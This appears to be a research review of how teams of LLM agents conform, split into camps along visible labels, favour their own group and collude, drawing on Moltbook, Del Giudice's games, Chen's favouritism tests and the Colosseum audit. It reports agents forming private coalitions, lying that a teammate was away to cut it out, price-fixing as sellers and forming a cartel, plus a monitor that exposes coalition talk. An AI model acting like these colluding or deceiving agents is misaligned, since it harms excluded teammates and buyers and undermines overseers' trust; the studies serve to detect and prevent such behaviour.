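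The low level of conflict is less reassuring given that nearly two thirds of the comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents operate. By default, each agent fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through its steps. When the site imposed new limits on posting, the agents' behaviour changed immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. This also supports the first group of sceptics, since the agents' social behaviour largely followed the instructions.

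Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook's agents influenced one another. They compared each agent's new posts with its most and least popular earlier ones. The new posts were no closer in meaning to the popular ones than if popularity scores had been assigned at random. Commenting on another agent's post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it. After the first few days, the most prominent accounts held only a small share of the influence on the site. A few accounts still stood out each day, but these kept changing, so no lasting leaders appeared.

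These findings also count against conformity, because an agent that others can't influence won't adopt the majority's view or join an alliance. They support inertia, perhaps only under Moltbook's conditions, where agents had no shared job to finish and no budget to compete for.

Other researchers found more social behaviour on the same site. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, although agents usually withdrew before a quarrel escalated. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a phase of "tribal bonding" in the first two days, but its subtitle calls the agents' sociality an illusion. Withdrawal is fairly harmless on a discussion site, but in a team it could amount to exclusion if the programmer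 needed answers from three agents and all of them stopped replying.

Evidence from an older site, Chirper.ai, suggests the opposite. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, examined 7 million posts by 32,000 agents over about a year. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones. The similarity between connected agents also grew about sixfold in a year. This happened even among agents that started without a written personality, so shared starting instructions can't fully explain it.

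Each Chirper agent had a memory of its past posts and actions. Zerhoudi and colleagues say Moltbook's agents have no lasting memory between sessions, but Li and colleagues classify them as having one. If memory explains the difference between the sites, working teams may be more like Chirper, because they often keep shared records. An agent that prefers similar agents and becomes more like them could help form a faction without setting out to oppose anyone.

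### Agents that make the same choice

Agents may also agree because they are nearly identical. In Anthropic's experiments, some agents chose the same name for their code branch. In a writing workshop, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a group had to create something impressive on its own, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents could talk to each other.

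Agents that behave alike can cause harm without being rivals. In a repeated game where players choose to cooperate or defect, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all submitted requests so often that one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Each agent was just trying to get its own job done in the same way as the others, but a team's developer might mistake this for a struggle over resources.

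Similar agents might find it hard to form a lasting coalition against a peer, because they would tend to make the same offers and judge work by the same standards. But they could also all make the same mistake about a peer. If the programmer's code looks faulty to one copy of a model, it will probably look faulty to two more, so three rejections provide little more evidence of a fault than one. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

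### When the majority is wrong

Conformity becomes dangerous when only one agent has the evidence that should change the group's decision. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile" task, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts known only to individuals favour the right one. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes.

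Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the task itself wasn't too hard for the models. The hard part was getting agents to volunteer what they alone knew, and getting the others to take it seriously even when it contradicted an apparent consensus. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models may largely overcome this, although its groups still did worse than one well-informed agent.

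Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied how a mistaken group affects one agent. A representative agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and made the final decision. The researchers told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the models tested lost little accuracy with one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five peers were wrong, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%.

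Wrong peers were also more persuasive when they ran on a more capable model. A single wrong peer did more harm when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, lowering the accuracy of a mid-sized model by about 10 percentage points on some questions. That model was also vulnerable to peers that stressed their expertise or presented a formal argument, while a smaller model from the same family wasn't.

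Ko and colleagues call the effect of numbers social conformity, but part of it may be ordinary reasoning from bad evidence. The prompt told the representative to take its peers' answers into account, and three wrong peers supply three arguments as well as three votes. The study also used mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, and each decision took a single turn. The PIMMUR rerun of the herd experiment is another reason for caution, because its agents followed the majority less when they learned its opinion through discussion. Conformity, like rivalry, may look stronger when the set-up plainly shows agents what the majority thinks.

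### How a group could turn on an innocent member

Even if agents never compete, conformity could spread one agent's accusation. Suppose the website shows wrong fares because the researcher supplied bad data, but the tester writes a long message blaming the programmer. The writer, who has seen the wrong fares and the message, agrees. The data file would clear the programmer, but only the programmer has checked it, and groups in hidden-profile tasks tend to overlook information that only one member has. The tester and the writer then reject the programmer's next request, though neither planned to harm it.

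The experiments suggest that a lone accuser would often fail to persuade the team, since one saboteur barely affected the teams Pappu and colleagues studied, and most of Ko and colleagues' models resisted one or two wrong peers. An accusation would be more dangerous once several agents had repeated it, or if it came from a capable agent that argued at length. But none of these experiments involved an accusation. The agents were answering questions or choosing between options, and they may judge differently when deciding whether to blame a peer.

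Making agents more sceptical in general wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent has to resist a false accuser and still trust a lone peer whose evidence contradicts the group. Anthropic points out that human institutions deal with this by making trust conditional, for example when a court discounts testimony from an interested party but protects a lone witness. Anthropic also tested whether an agent could notice that one of four sources was lying to it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

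If conformity explains most group action against a peer, agents should turn on whichever member someone accuses first, even when they have nothing to gain by removing it. Votes should be close to unanimous, because conforming agents have no reason to keep a coalition small. Rejections should be much less common when earlier votes are hidden, or when a team mixes models from different companies, which would be less likely to share a mistake. Raising the reward for excluding someone should make little difference. Conformity would not easily explain two agents that kept voting together against an openly opposed majority, or that switched partners whenever they got a better offer.

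## Whether groups split when there is nothing to gain

If agents ally only for a payoff, they have no reason to form camps in a task where the whole group succeeds or fails together. Agents could still form camps by imitating people, who often side with others who share a name or a badge. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this by putting agents running on different models into one group and varying what they knew about each other. The groups split along whatever labels the agents could see. It is less clear whether they split out of loyalty, to coordinate votes, or for some other reason.

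### Two games and four kinds of label

The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Groups of 9 agents mixed three families, groups of 12 mixed four, and groups of 25 mixed all five. Some groups had the same number of agents from each family. In others one family had more agents than the rest, as in a group of nine with four, three and two agents per family.

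Every round, each agent cast a vote, then sent that vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. In Leader Election, the group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, the group had to keep removing members until it was no larger than the smallest family had been at the start. A group of nine agents in three equal families, for example, had to shrink to three. The researchers gave the agents no personalities, private goals or individual rewards.

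They ran each configuration 50 times and varied the labels:

- With no labels, a peer appeared only under a number, such as "agent_0".
- With true labels, the agents saw their own model family and everyone else's.
- With shuffled labels, every agent had a false family name, which it and its peers both saw.
- With colour labels, words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names. The colours matched the real families in some runs and cut across them in others.

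### Measuring a faction

The researchers turned each game into a network of links between agents. The link from agent A to agent B has this weight:

weight = (times B's next vote matched the vote A had sent it) ÷ (times A wrote to B)

Suppose the programmer and the tester share a label and the writer has a different one. The programmer sends the tester five messages, and the tester's next vote matches the programmer's after four of them, so the weight is 4/5 = 0.8. The programmer also sends the writer five messages, and the writer's next vote matches after two of them, so the weight for this pair is 2/5 = 0.4.

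The edge density ratio is the average weight between agents with the same label divided by the average weight between agents with different labels. If the two links above were typical of their group, the ratio would be 0.8/0.4 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean labels made no difference.

The averages count pairs that never had contact as zero, so the ratio reflects both whom agents write to and whom they agree with. For example, agents might match every correspondent's vote 40% of the time, but write to all the peers who share their label and only half of the others. The averages would then be 0.4 and 0.2, again giving a ratio of 2, even though no agent was more easily persuaded by its own side.

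A high ratio doesn't by itself mean that the group has separated into camps. To check for camps, a clustering program sorts the agents by how often their votes matched, without using the labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then compares the program's clusters with the labels. Mutual information is the amount that knowing an agent's cluster reveals about its label. The adjustment subtracts what one would expect by chance:

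AMI = (observed information − chance information) ÷ (maximum information − chance information)

AMI is 1 if the clusters match the labels exactly, and about 0 if they match no better than chance. Del Giudice and colleagues called an experiment factional only if it passed two statistical tests on the density ratio and two on AMI.

### What the labels changed

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names passed, and none of the 12 without labels did. The table gives AMI only for groups with equal-sized families, while the success rates also include groups with families of unequal size.

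| Task | Agents | AMI, no labels | AMI, true labels | AMI, shuffled labels | Success, no labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 100.0% | 88.7% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 82.5% | 50.0% |
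| Exclusion | 25 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| Science questions | 12 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 72.2% | 64.1% |

When the labels were false, the clusters followed the labels and mostly did not match the real models. The only two exceptions in the games came from groups of nine agents, made up of model families with four, three and two members. In those groups, giving every agent a false label meant giving all the members of one real family the same label, so the division by label overlapped with the division by real model.

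The agents were unlikely to spot a false label. When the prompt contained no label and the models were asked which family they belonged to, they named the right one in 35% of answers. When the prompt contained a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their real family in 11%.

Colours also split the groups, so the reputations of the model families can't be the whole cause. In Exclusion, colours could produce a stronger split than names. Nine agents in equal groups reached an AMI of 0.95 with colours that cut across the real families, compared with 0.69 with shuffled family names.

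Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether agents might be recognising a familiar writing style. They calculated the probability that each agent's model assigned to its peers' messages, and to their votes given what the agent had read. Models assigned slightly higher probabilities to messages from their own family, whether or not the agents saw labels. For votes, the gap was very small without labels and larger with them, and when the labels were shuffled, it followed the false names. The groups still split when the researchers removed Gemma, and when they gave every model the same settings for random variation in its output.

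### The cost of the split

Groups that saw the true labels took about 40% more rounds to elect a leader and generated about 80% more text. The researchers report that seeing the labels lowered success across the games from 96% to 81%. Those are also the averages for the five game set-ups other than Exclusion with 25 agents. In that set-up, even unlabelled groups nearly always ran out of time.

The split also appeared when there was a correct answer to find. Groups of agents discussed each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, and voted for a representative, whose answer became the group's. Groups with true labels were right less often, partly because some never elected anyone.

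In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, it heard from two Qwen peers that both had the wrong answer, and it switched to that answer. The agent it had voted for was later elected with seven of nine votes, and the group got the question wrong. A single run can't show how common this was, but it shows how choosing allies by label could make a group lose information it already had.

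### Was there really nothing to gain?

Exclusion forced agents to vote for a removal, but no prompt instructed them to group by label. However, the prompts may have suggested that grouping could be useful. An elected leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on their orders, so an agent might have cared who was elected. Under the Exclusion prompt, each agent would win if few enough agents remained, but it was unclear whether agents already removed would win too. An agent that assumed they wouldn't had a reason to look for allies. The target number of survivors was also the size of the smallest family. Del Giudice and colleagues chose that number so that any family could supply all the survivors, but it also made a family an obvious choice of who should stay.

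These hints alone can't explain the split, because unlabelled groups read the same rules. But they could have made labels matter more than they would in ordinary work. The prompt for the science questions had no survivors and no orders from humans, and the groups still split, though their AMI was lower than in Exclusion and close to the values for Leader Election.

AMI compares clusters with model families, so an unlabelled group that split in some other way, such as by who wrote to whom in the first round, would also score near zero. The results show that labels determine where a group divides. They are weaker evidence that a group without labels stays united, although the unlabelled groups did reach their decisions faster.

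### Labels as a way to coordinate votes

A shared label might serve as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people settle on because it stands out when they need to match each other's choices. An agent that can write to only two peers per round can't consult the whole group. A label gives it a reason to prefer one ally or candidate to another, which it would mostly lack if it knew its peers only by number.

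Some transcripts fit this explanation. In the first round of one Exclusion game, an agent labelled Nemotron reasoned that it didn't yet know the others' strategies, so it could try coordinating with the other Nemotron agents. Other agents sounded more partisan. One that ran on Qwen but was labelled GPT argued, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." In the same election, an agent labelled Nemotron objected to appeals to lineage and offered itself as a neutral candidate.

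Labelled groups were slower than unlabelled ones, which suggests that labels did not help the whole group coordinate. The agents may still have only wanted to coordinate and chosen a poor way of doing it, because several labels create several focal points. A leader in a group of nine needs seven votes, and the largest family had at most four members, so each family could quickly agree on its own candidate and leave the group stuck. In Exclusion, two families of three can vote out the members of another family, but then six agents remain and a removal takes four votes, one more than either family has.

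The measures also don't show whether the camps were hostile to each other. In Exclusion, agents that vote alike are trying to remove someone, but neither measure takes the target's label into account. One agent labelled Gemma did propose a GPT-labelled target to cut "Gpt from 3 to 2", but a selected transcript can't show a general pattern. Counting how many votes went to other families could show one. In a group of nine with three equal families, six of an agent's eight possible targets have a different label, so about 75% of votes would go to other families by chance. A much higher share would be evidence that the camps were targeting outsiders.

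### Favouring a group that means nothing

Minimal-group experiments are psychologists' standard method for testing how little it takes to make people favour their own side. In the experiments Henri Tajfel published in 1970, the groups were arbitrary and membership had no material consequences. People still favoured their own group, as *Truth or Tribe* (2026) summarises the result.

Agents behave similarly in a close copy of the task. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 64 agents into two groups. Each agent allocated points to two others by choosing one of 13 options. In one version, option 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, option 7 gave 12 to each, and option 13 gave 7 and 18. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to option 7. When the first recipient came from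 the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average was 4.17, close to option 4, which gave 15 points to the agent's own side and 9 to the other. The bias also grew over repeated interactions.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Wang and colleagues argue that models pick up group bias from human writing, along with a norm of fairness towards humans that applies only when they believe they are dealing with a human. When the researchers tampered with the agents' profiles or memories to plant the belief that the other side wasn't human, the bias came back. The bias therefore depends more on this belief than on a fixed preference for AI systems, since the agents had treated a group of humans evenly until then.

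### When favouritism costs something

In experiments like these, an agent gives up nothing by favouring its group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much this matters, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents then made single decisions under controlled conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own side minus the points it gave the other.

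When agents could not keep points for themselves, a label alone had a large effect on twelve of the OpenAI models, typically about 6 points. When agents had that option, the effect fell to about 2 points (from 6.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini). The wording of the task without this option also contributed. When Chen deleted a sentence reminding the agent that it would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter.

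The agents' history then mattered more than the label. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, playing the ten rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in the costly version. The agents even extended this favouritism to strangers with a group label.

To test how this history affected the agents, Chen replaced it with invented records. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was close to zero. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on all 15 models did the same. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the stronger models, favouritism was 9.0 points after a record of groups favouring themselves, 0.2 after an equal record and −9.0 after the reversed one. The reversal is hard to explain as attachment to a group. It also partly answers the worry that models recognise famous experiments, because an agent acting out Tajfel's theory wouldn't favour the other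 group.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest how group favouritism may start. In games where the history came from the agents' own earlier moves, Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. When given an invented record of groups favouring themselves, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. Chen concludes that Astra was conforming in both cases, and that its equal first moves had set a norm of equal splits. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

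An individual's past behaviour could also matter more to agents than their group's. Chen gave agents a record in which groups favoured themselves, but one member of their own group had been stingy to them and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. When an invented record showed two members of their own group targeting them and the rest going along, agents on 12 models gave much less even to uninvolved members, mostly keeping the points instead of giving them to the other side. The agent's attachment to its group usually recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders than when it received an apology or got the points back.

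Chen's results suggest a different reading of the factionalism games. Agents lost none of their own points by voting in those games, and Chen found that labels had the most influence under that condition. A few early votes along label lines could also have set a norm that agents followed in later rounds. But Chen studied how agents shared points, not how they voted, and the effects were fragile on some models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only models from other families or from OpenAI's separate open-weight line.

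### Expecting a similar agent to choose the same way

An agent might also favour a peer with the same label out of self-interest, if it takes the label as a sign that they will make the same decisions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

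The calculation changes if one player's decision is evidence of the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) models this with a number *b*, the chance that if one player switches strategy, the other switches too. If both are cooperating, a player that switches to defection can expect *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b* points. Continuing to cooperate gives 3. Cooperation is therefore stable in this example when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*b*, or when *b* is at least 0.5. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

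Many models act as if they accept it. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that. GPT-4o was inconsistent throughout. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

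The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own score and showed little concern for the players' joint welfare. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depended on whether an agent expected the other to reason the same way, not on whether they shared a model. An outside observer could mistake such cooperation for loyalty between agents that share a model.

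This could explain some of the splits along family names, since two Gemma agents may well think alike. It explains the colours less well, because the name "teal" gives no information about how an agent reasons. But Kundu and colleagues found that it made little difference what a similarity score was based on, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores made of random noise, so a meaningless colour might be enough. However, cooperation was harder to achieve with more than two players, and the factions formed in groups of nine or more.

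### Hiding the labels

Whatever the cause, removing the labels prevented the split. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only information relevant to the job, such as what a peer is good at. The software that manages the team can keep the model names for assigning work and tracing faults.

Research on a related bias supports anonymity. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied agents that revised their answers after seeing a peer's. The prompt usually shows which answer is the agent's own. On medical questions, one Qwen model that disagreed with its peer adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. When the answers were unmarked, it adopted the peer's 51% of the time and kept its own 49% of the time. Anonymity made the model 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but also 15% less likely to correct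 its own mistake when the peer was right. The agents had no group labels, so the result concerns deference to a peer rather than factions.

Hiding group labels may not end favouritism in a team that already has a history. When Chen hid the labels after ten rounds, agents continued to favour the peers they remembered as members of their group. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, favouritism fell to about zero only when those peers also appeared under new names. But new names would also erase the individual records that let the stronger models recognise a generous outsider. The sensible arrangement for the team of four would be to leave out model names from the start and give each agent its own permanent name.

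Descriptions of ability might also divide a team, as colours do, if two agents share one such as "strong coder". Leaving these descriptions out would make the expert harder to find, and Pappu and colleagues' stronger teams did better when they knew who the expert was. Giving each agent a different description would avoid creating a shared label.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

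Researchers could start with Del Giudice and colleagues' games and deduct points from each agent's own score for every extra round. If the camps then dissolved, the agents would seem to have split only because there was no penalty. Researchers could also keep the labels visible but add a simple tie-breaking rule, such as backing the agent with the lowest number. If the camps disappeared, the labels had probably served to coordinate votes. A third test could begin the game with invented rounds in which agents supported peers with other labels. Agents that conform to what they have seen should then continue to do so.

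None of these changes would show whether labels affect ordinary work. To test that, researchers could have agents review the same code several times, changing only whether the author's label matches the reviewer's. Some of the code would need to have a known fault, and reviewers would need to lose time on their own tasks when they reject good work. If agents still rejected sound code more often when its author had a different label, the split would harm a peer without benefiting anyone.

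## What a subgroup does when it can gain at the others' expense

Agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games gained nothing by forming camps. Two agents have a clearer reason to ally when working together can get them better jobs or higher prices. Researchers have tested whether agents form such alliances among both teammates and competitors.

### Measuring what a coalition costs

In February 2026, Nakamura and colleagues published Colosseum, a framework for auditing agents that work as teammates. It treats a team's job as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls some of the decisions and a formula scores the combined result. In one task, six agents acting for software engineers share out tickets, which are small jobs such as writing a feature or testing it. Each agent takes at most one ticket. The team gains points for every ticket taken, with more for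 urgent ones, and loses points when agents take work they are bad at or when two choose the same ticket. In the other tasks, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies through hospitals.

Because a formula scores every possible combination of choices, an auditor can calculate how the team would have done if two agents had chosen differently, without running the agents again. Suppose the programmer, the tester and the writer must each take one of three jobs on the train-fare website. These invented numbers are the points each agent would add to the team's score:

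| Agent | Fare calculator | Search box | Help text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Tester | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Writer | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The team does best if the programmer builds the fare calculator, the tester builds the search box and the writer produces the help text, for a total of 10 + 5 + 6 = 21. But suppose the tester and the writer agree in private that the tester will claim the fare calculator first. The writer keeps the help text, the programmer has to take the search box, and the team scores 7 + 6 + 6 = 19. The regret is the difference:

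regret = 21 − 19 = 2

The pair's own points have risen from 11 to 13, while the programmer's have fallen from 10 to 6.

Nakamura and colleagues model a colluding agent as one that behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of two scores:

(1 − λ) × team's score + λ × coalition's score

An agent with λ = 0 is loyal to the team, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the coalition. In the example, the best division for the team is worth 21(1 − λ) + 11λ = 21 − 10λ to the tester and the writer, and the collusive division is worth 19(1 − λ) + 13λ = 19 − 6λ, so they prefer to collude when λ is above 0.5.

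Regret would miss the programmer's loss entirely if the tester could add 9 points on the fare calculator instead of 7. The team would then score 21 either way, yet the programmer would still be 4 points worse off. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate a *coalition advantage*. For each agent, they work out how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. They then subtract the coalition's average shortfall from the outsiders' average shortfall. The programmer fell 4 points short of its best job, and the tester and the writer both got theirs, so the advantage is 4. (This assumes that the penalty for duplicate choices comes off the team's score and not an agent's own.)

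The coalition advantage still doesn't show how losses are divided among the outsiders. In a team of six with a coalition of two, it is the same whether one outsider loses 4 points or all four lose 1 point each. Neither measure can therefore show whether a coalition has singled out a victim.

### What teammates did with a private channel

The experiments on the ticket task differed in how much they asked of the two agents in the suspected coalition:

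| Condition | What the two agents had | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The ordinary prompt and the public channel | Unprompted |
| Private channel | The same, plus a channel for the two of them | Permitted |
| Simple prompt | A private channel and an order to maximise the coalition's joint reward | Instructed |
| Deceptive prompts | The same, with permission or orders to mislead the others | Instructed |

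Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models ten times each with the private channel and ten times without it. They picked the pair at random and presented the private channel in the same way as the public one. A language model then rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and the researchers calculated the coalition advantage from the agents' choices.

Across the 19 models, agents talked more like colluders when they had a private channel, which raised the average rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The channel did not reliably help them get better jobs. It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so this could easily be chance. For comparison, GPT-5.4 mini agents with orders to collude reached an advantage of about 3.8.

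Some of the talk may have been innocent too. On one of the rating scales, clear coordination "consistent with collusion" scores 3 out of 5, and two teammates that privately agree who will do what might well earn that score. Three people who rated 36 of the transcripts broadly supported the language model's ratings, but they agreed with each other least on the scale about persuasion, deception and manipulation, the one closest to acting against a peer.

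One transcript describes a move against a particular teammate. Two agents running on Kimi K2, Zelda and Lennie, had a private channel and no instruction to collude. Zelda privately told Lennie that it would claim a ticket that another agent, Francesco, had just taken, because this "maximizes our coalition value". It then claimed the ticket on the public channel and expected Francesco to switch to a different one. However, Zelda also wrote that it could do the job at a lower cost than Francesco. If that was true, the swap may have been good for the team.

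GPT-4.1 mini was the best candidate for a model that colluded in its actions. The researchers expanded its test from 10 to 50 pairs of runs and found that the private channel raised the coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because they picked the model after it stood out in the first 10 pairs. The increase may also not reflect collusion, since two agents with an extra channel may get in each other's way less often. The collusion rating of the model's messages rose by only 0.13.

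Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three tasks, even when ordered to collude. This counts against the prediction that agents become more likely to ally as they get better at working out what benefits them. But the agents with only a private channel had no reason to value their own points above the team's, so a capable agent may have seen nothing to gain. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models realised they were in a test.

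### Why plans often failed

Agents told to collude often planned to do so but then made harmless choices. For Kimi K2, poor execution seems to have been the cause. The colluding agents did little better even when the researchers let them choose first and better tickets were available. The simple prompt produced a larger coalition advantage than more aggressive prompts that told the agents to deceive and manipulate their teammates.

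Models with larger increases in collusive talk did not show larger increases in coalition advantage. The correlation was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, both with and without orders to collude. An auditor that read only the messages would accuse many pairs that gained nothing and might miss a pair that gained without saying much.

Exposing the plans did reduce the gains. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition talk to the whole team. This reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even one that didn't affect others, so in a real team it would also report a lot of ordinary cooperation.

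### Persuading and misleading the others

A coalition may also need the other agents to help, for example by leaving a good ticket free. Nakamura and colleagues tested three ways of getting this help, and instructed colluding agents to use them. In an *authority nudge*, the agent presents itself as the organiser. In *helpful misdirection*, it presents a selfish plan as good for everyone, for instance by advising a teammate to avoid a ticket that has "high competition". In a *reciprocity trade*, it presents the plan as an exchange of favours.

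The researchers ran each tactic on three models and three networks, giving 27 combinations. Every agent could write to every other in the complete network, messages went through a central agent in the star, and the third network had random links. The coalition's average regret, which is lower when its members get better jobs, was below that of the control runs in only 13 of the 27 combinations, including seven of the nine in the star. The authority nudge cut GPT-4o mini's regret from 8.2 to 3.1 in the star but raised it from 3.6 to 9.4 in the random network. Results varied widely between runs, so these figures are weak evidence for any one tactic. In the hospital task, the researchers report that the tactics reduced regret significantly.

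In one experiment, which used the meeting task, the colluding agents did have a specific victim. They falsely claimed that this agent was away all week, which could lead the team to plan without it. GPT-4.1 mini agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers put a record of the victim's true availability in every agent's prompt, no agent believed the claim, even though the colluding agents sent about as many false messages as before.

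In a larger version, each adversary lied about a different agent. Adding adversaries generally made the team's schedule worse, but agents in the complete network and the star often rejected the lies. Every agent in those networks is at most two links from every other, so it could check a claim with a neighbour. These experiments show that a few agents could cut a teammate out of a project by lying about that teammate, and that a reliable record makes this much harder. They are not evidence that agents would choose to do this, because the adversaries were instructed to lie.

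### Competitors that gain by agreeing

Market games give agents a personal reward for colluding and leave the decision to them, which none of the Colosseum conditions did. Anthropic's pricing experiment was a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to slightly undercut the others until the price is close to cost. The sellers would all earn more if they agreed not to undercut each other.

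The sellers that agreed on minimum prices over a private channel started in the first round, when one offered to coordinate because "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This case is graded "rewarded" because the agents stood to gain from fixing prices but nobody had told them to.

When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since fierce competition would also lead identical sellers to one price. But competition should push that price down towards the wholesale price, which was 10 in the run Anthropic quotes, while tacit collusion would keep it clearly higher. Anthropic connects the collusion to the similarity of its agents, which weakens competition between them. The models may also have recognised the Bertrand game,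 a standard textbook exercise, and known that price-fixing is profitable.

Price-fixing has also appeared outside Anthropic's experiment. The post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which all participants were language-model agents. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on minimum prices and enforce them, although the prompt didn't suggest it. The buyers were also agents, so this was a coalition against other agents, but it harmed the buyers as a group rather than a chosen peer.

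### What happens to a member that cheats

Members of a price cartel have a reason to betray it. In another example with invented numbers, three sellers buy at 10 and agree to sell at 14, with 90 customers a round. Each serves 30 customers and earns 30 × 4 = 120. If one of them cuts its price to 13, it gets all 90 customers and earns 90 × 3 = 270, while the others earn nothing. If the others then sell at cost for the rest of the game, the cheat earns nothing more. Staying loyal earns 360 over three rounds but only 240 over two, so cheating earns more only in the last two rounds. Cheating earlier makes sense only if the others take a while to notice or soon forgive it.

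Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School saw a cartel of AI agents break up over the chance to gain at the others' expense. In their study with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business simulations, 20 models each ran a simulated vending machine for a year. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that the agents started with $500, found their own suppliers and set their own prices. Some ran their businesses alone, while others shared a market of four and could email their rivals. The set-up counts as rewarded because the researchers told the agents to maximise profit, and neither told them to break rules nor forbade it.

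Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The alliance fractured after one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". The language was hostile, but the undercutting took sales from the agent that complained, which is enough to explain its response without assuming a grudge.

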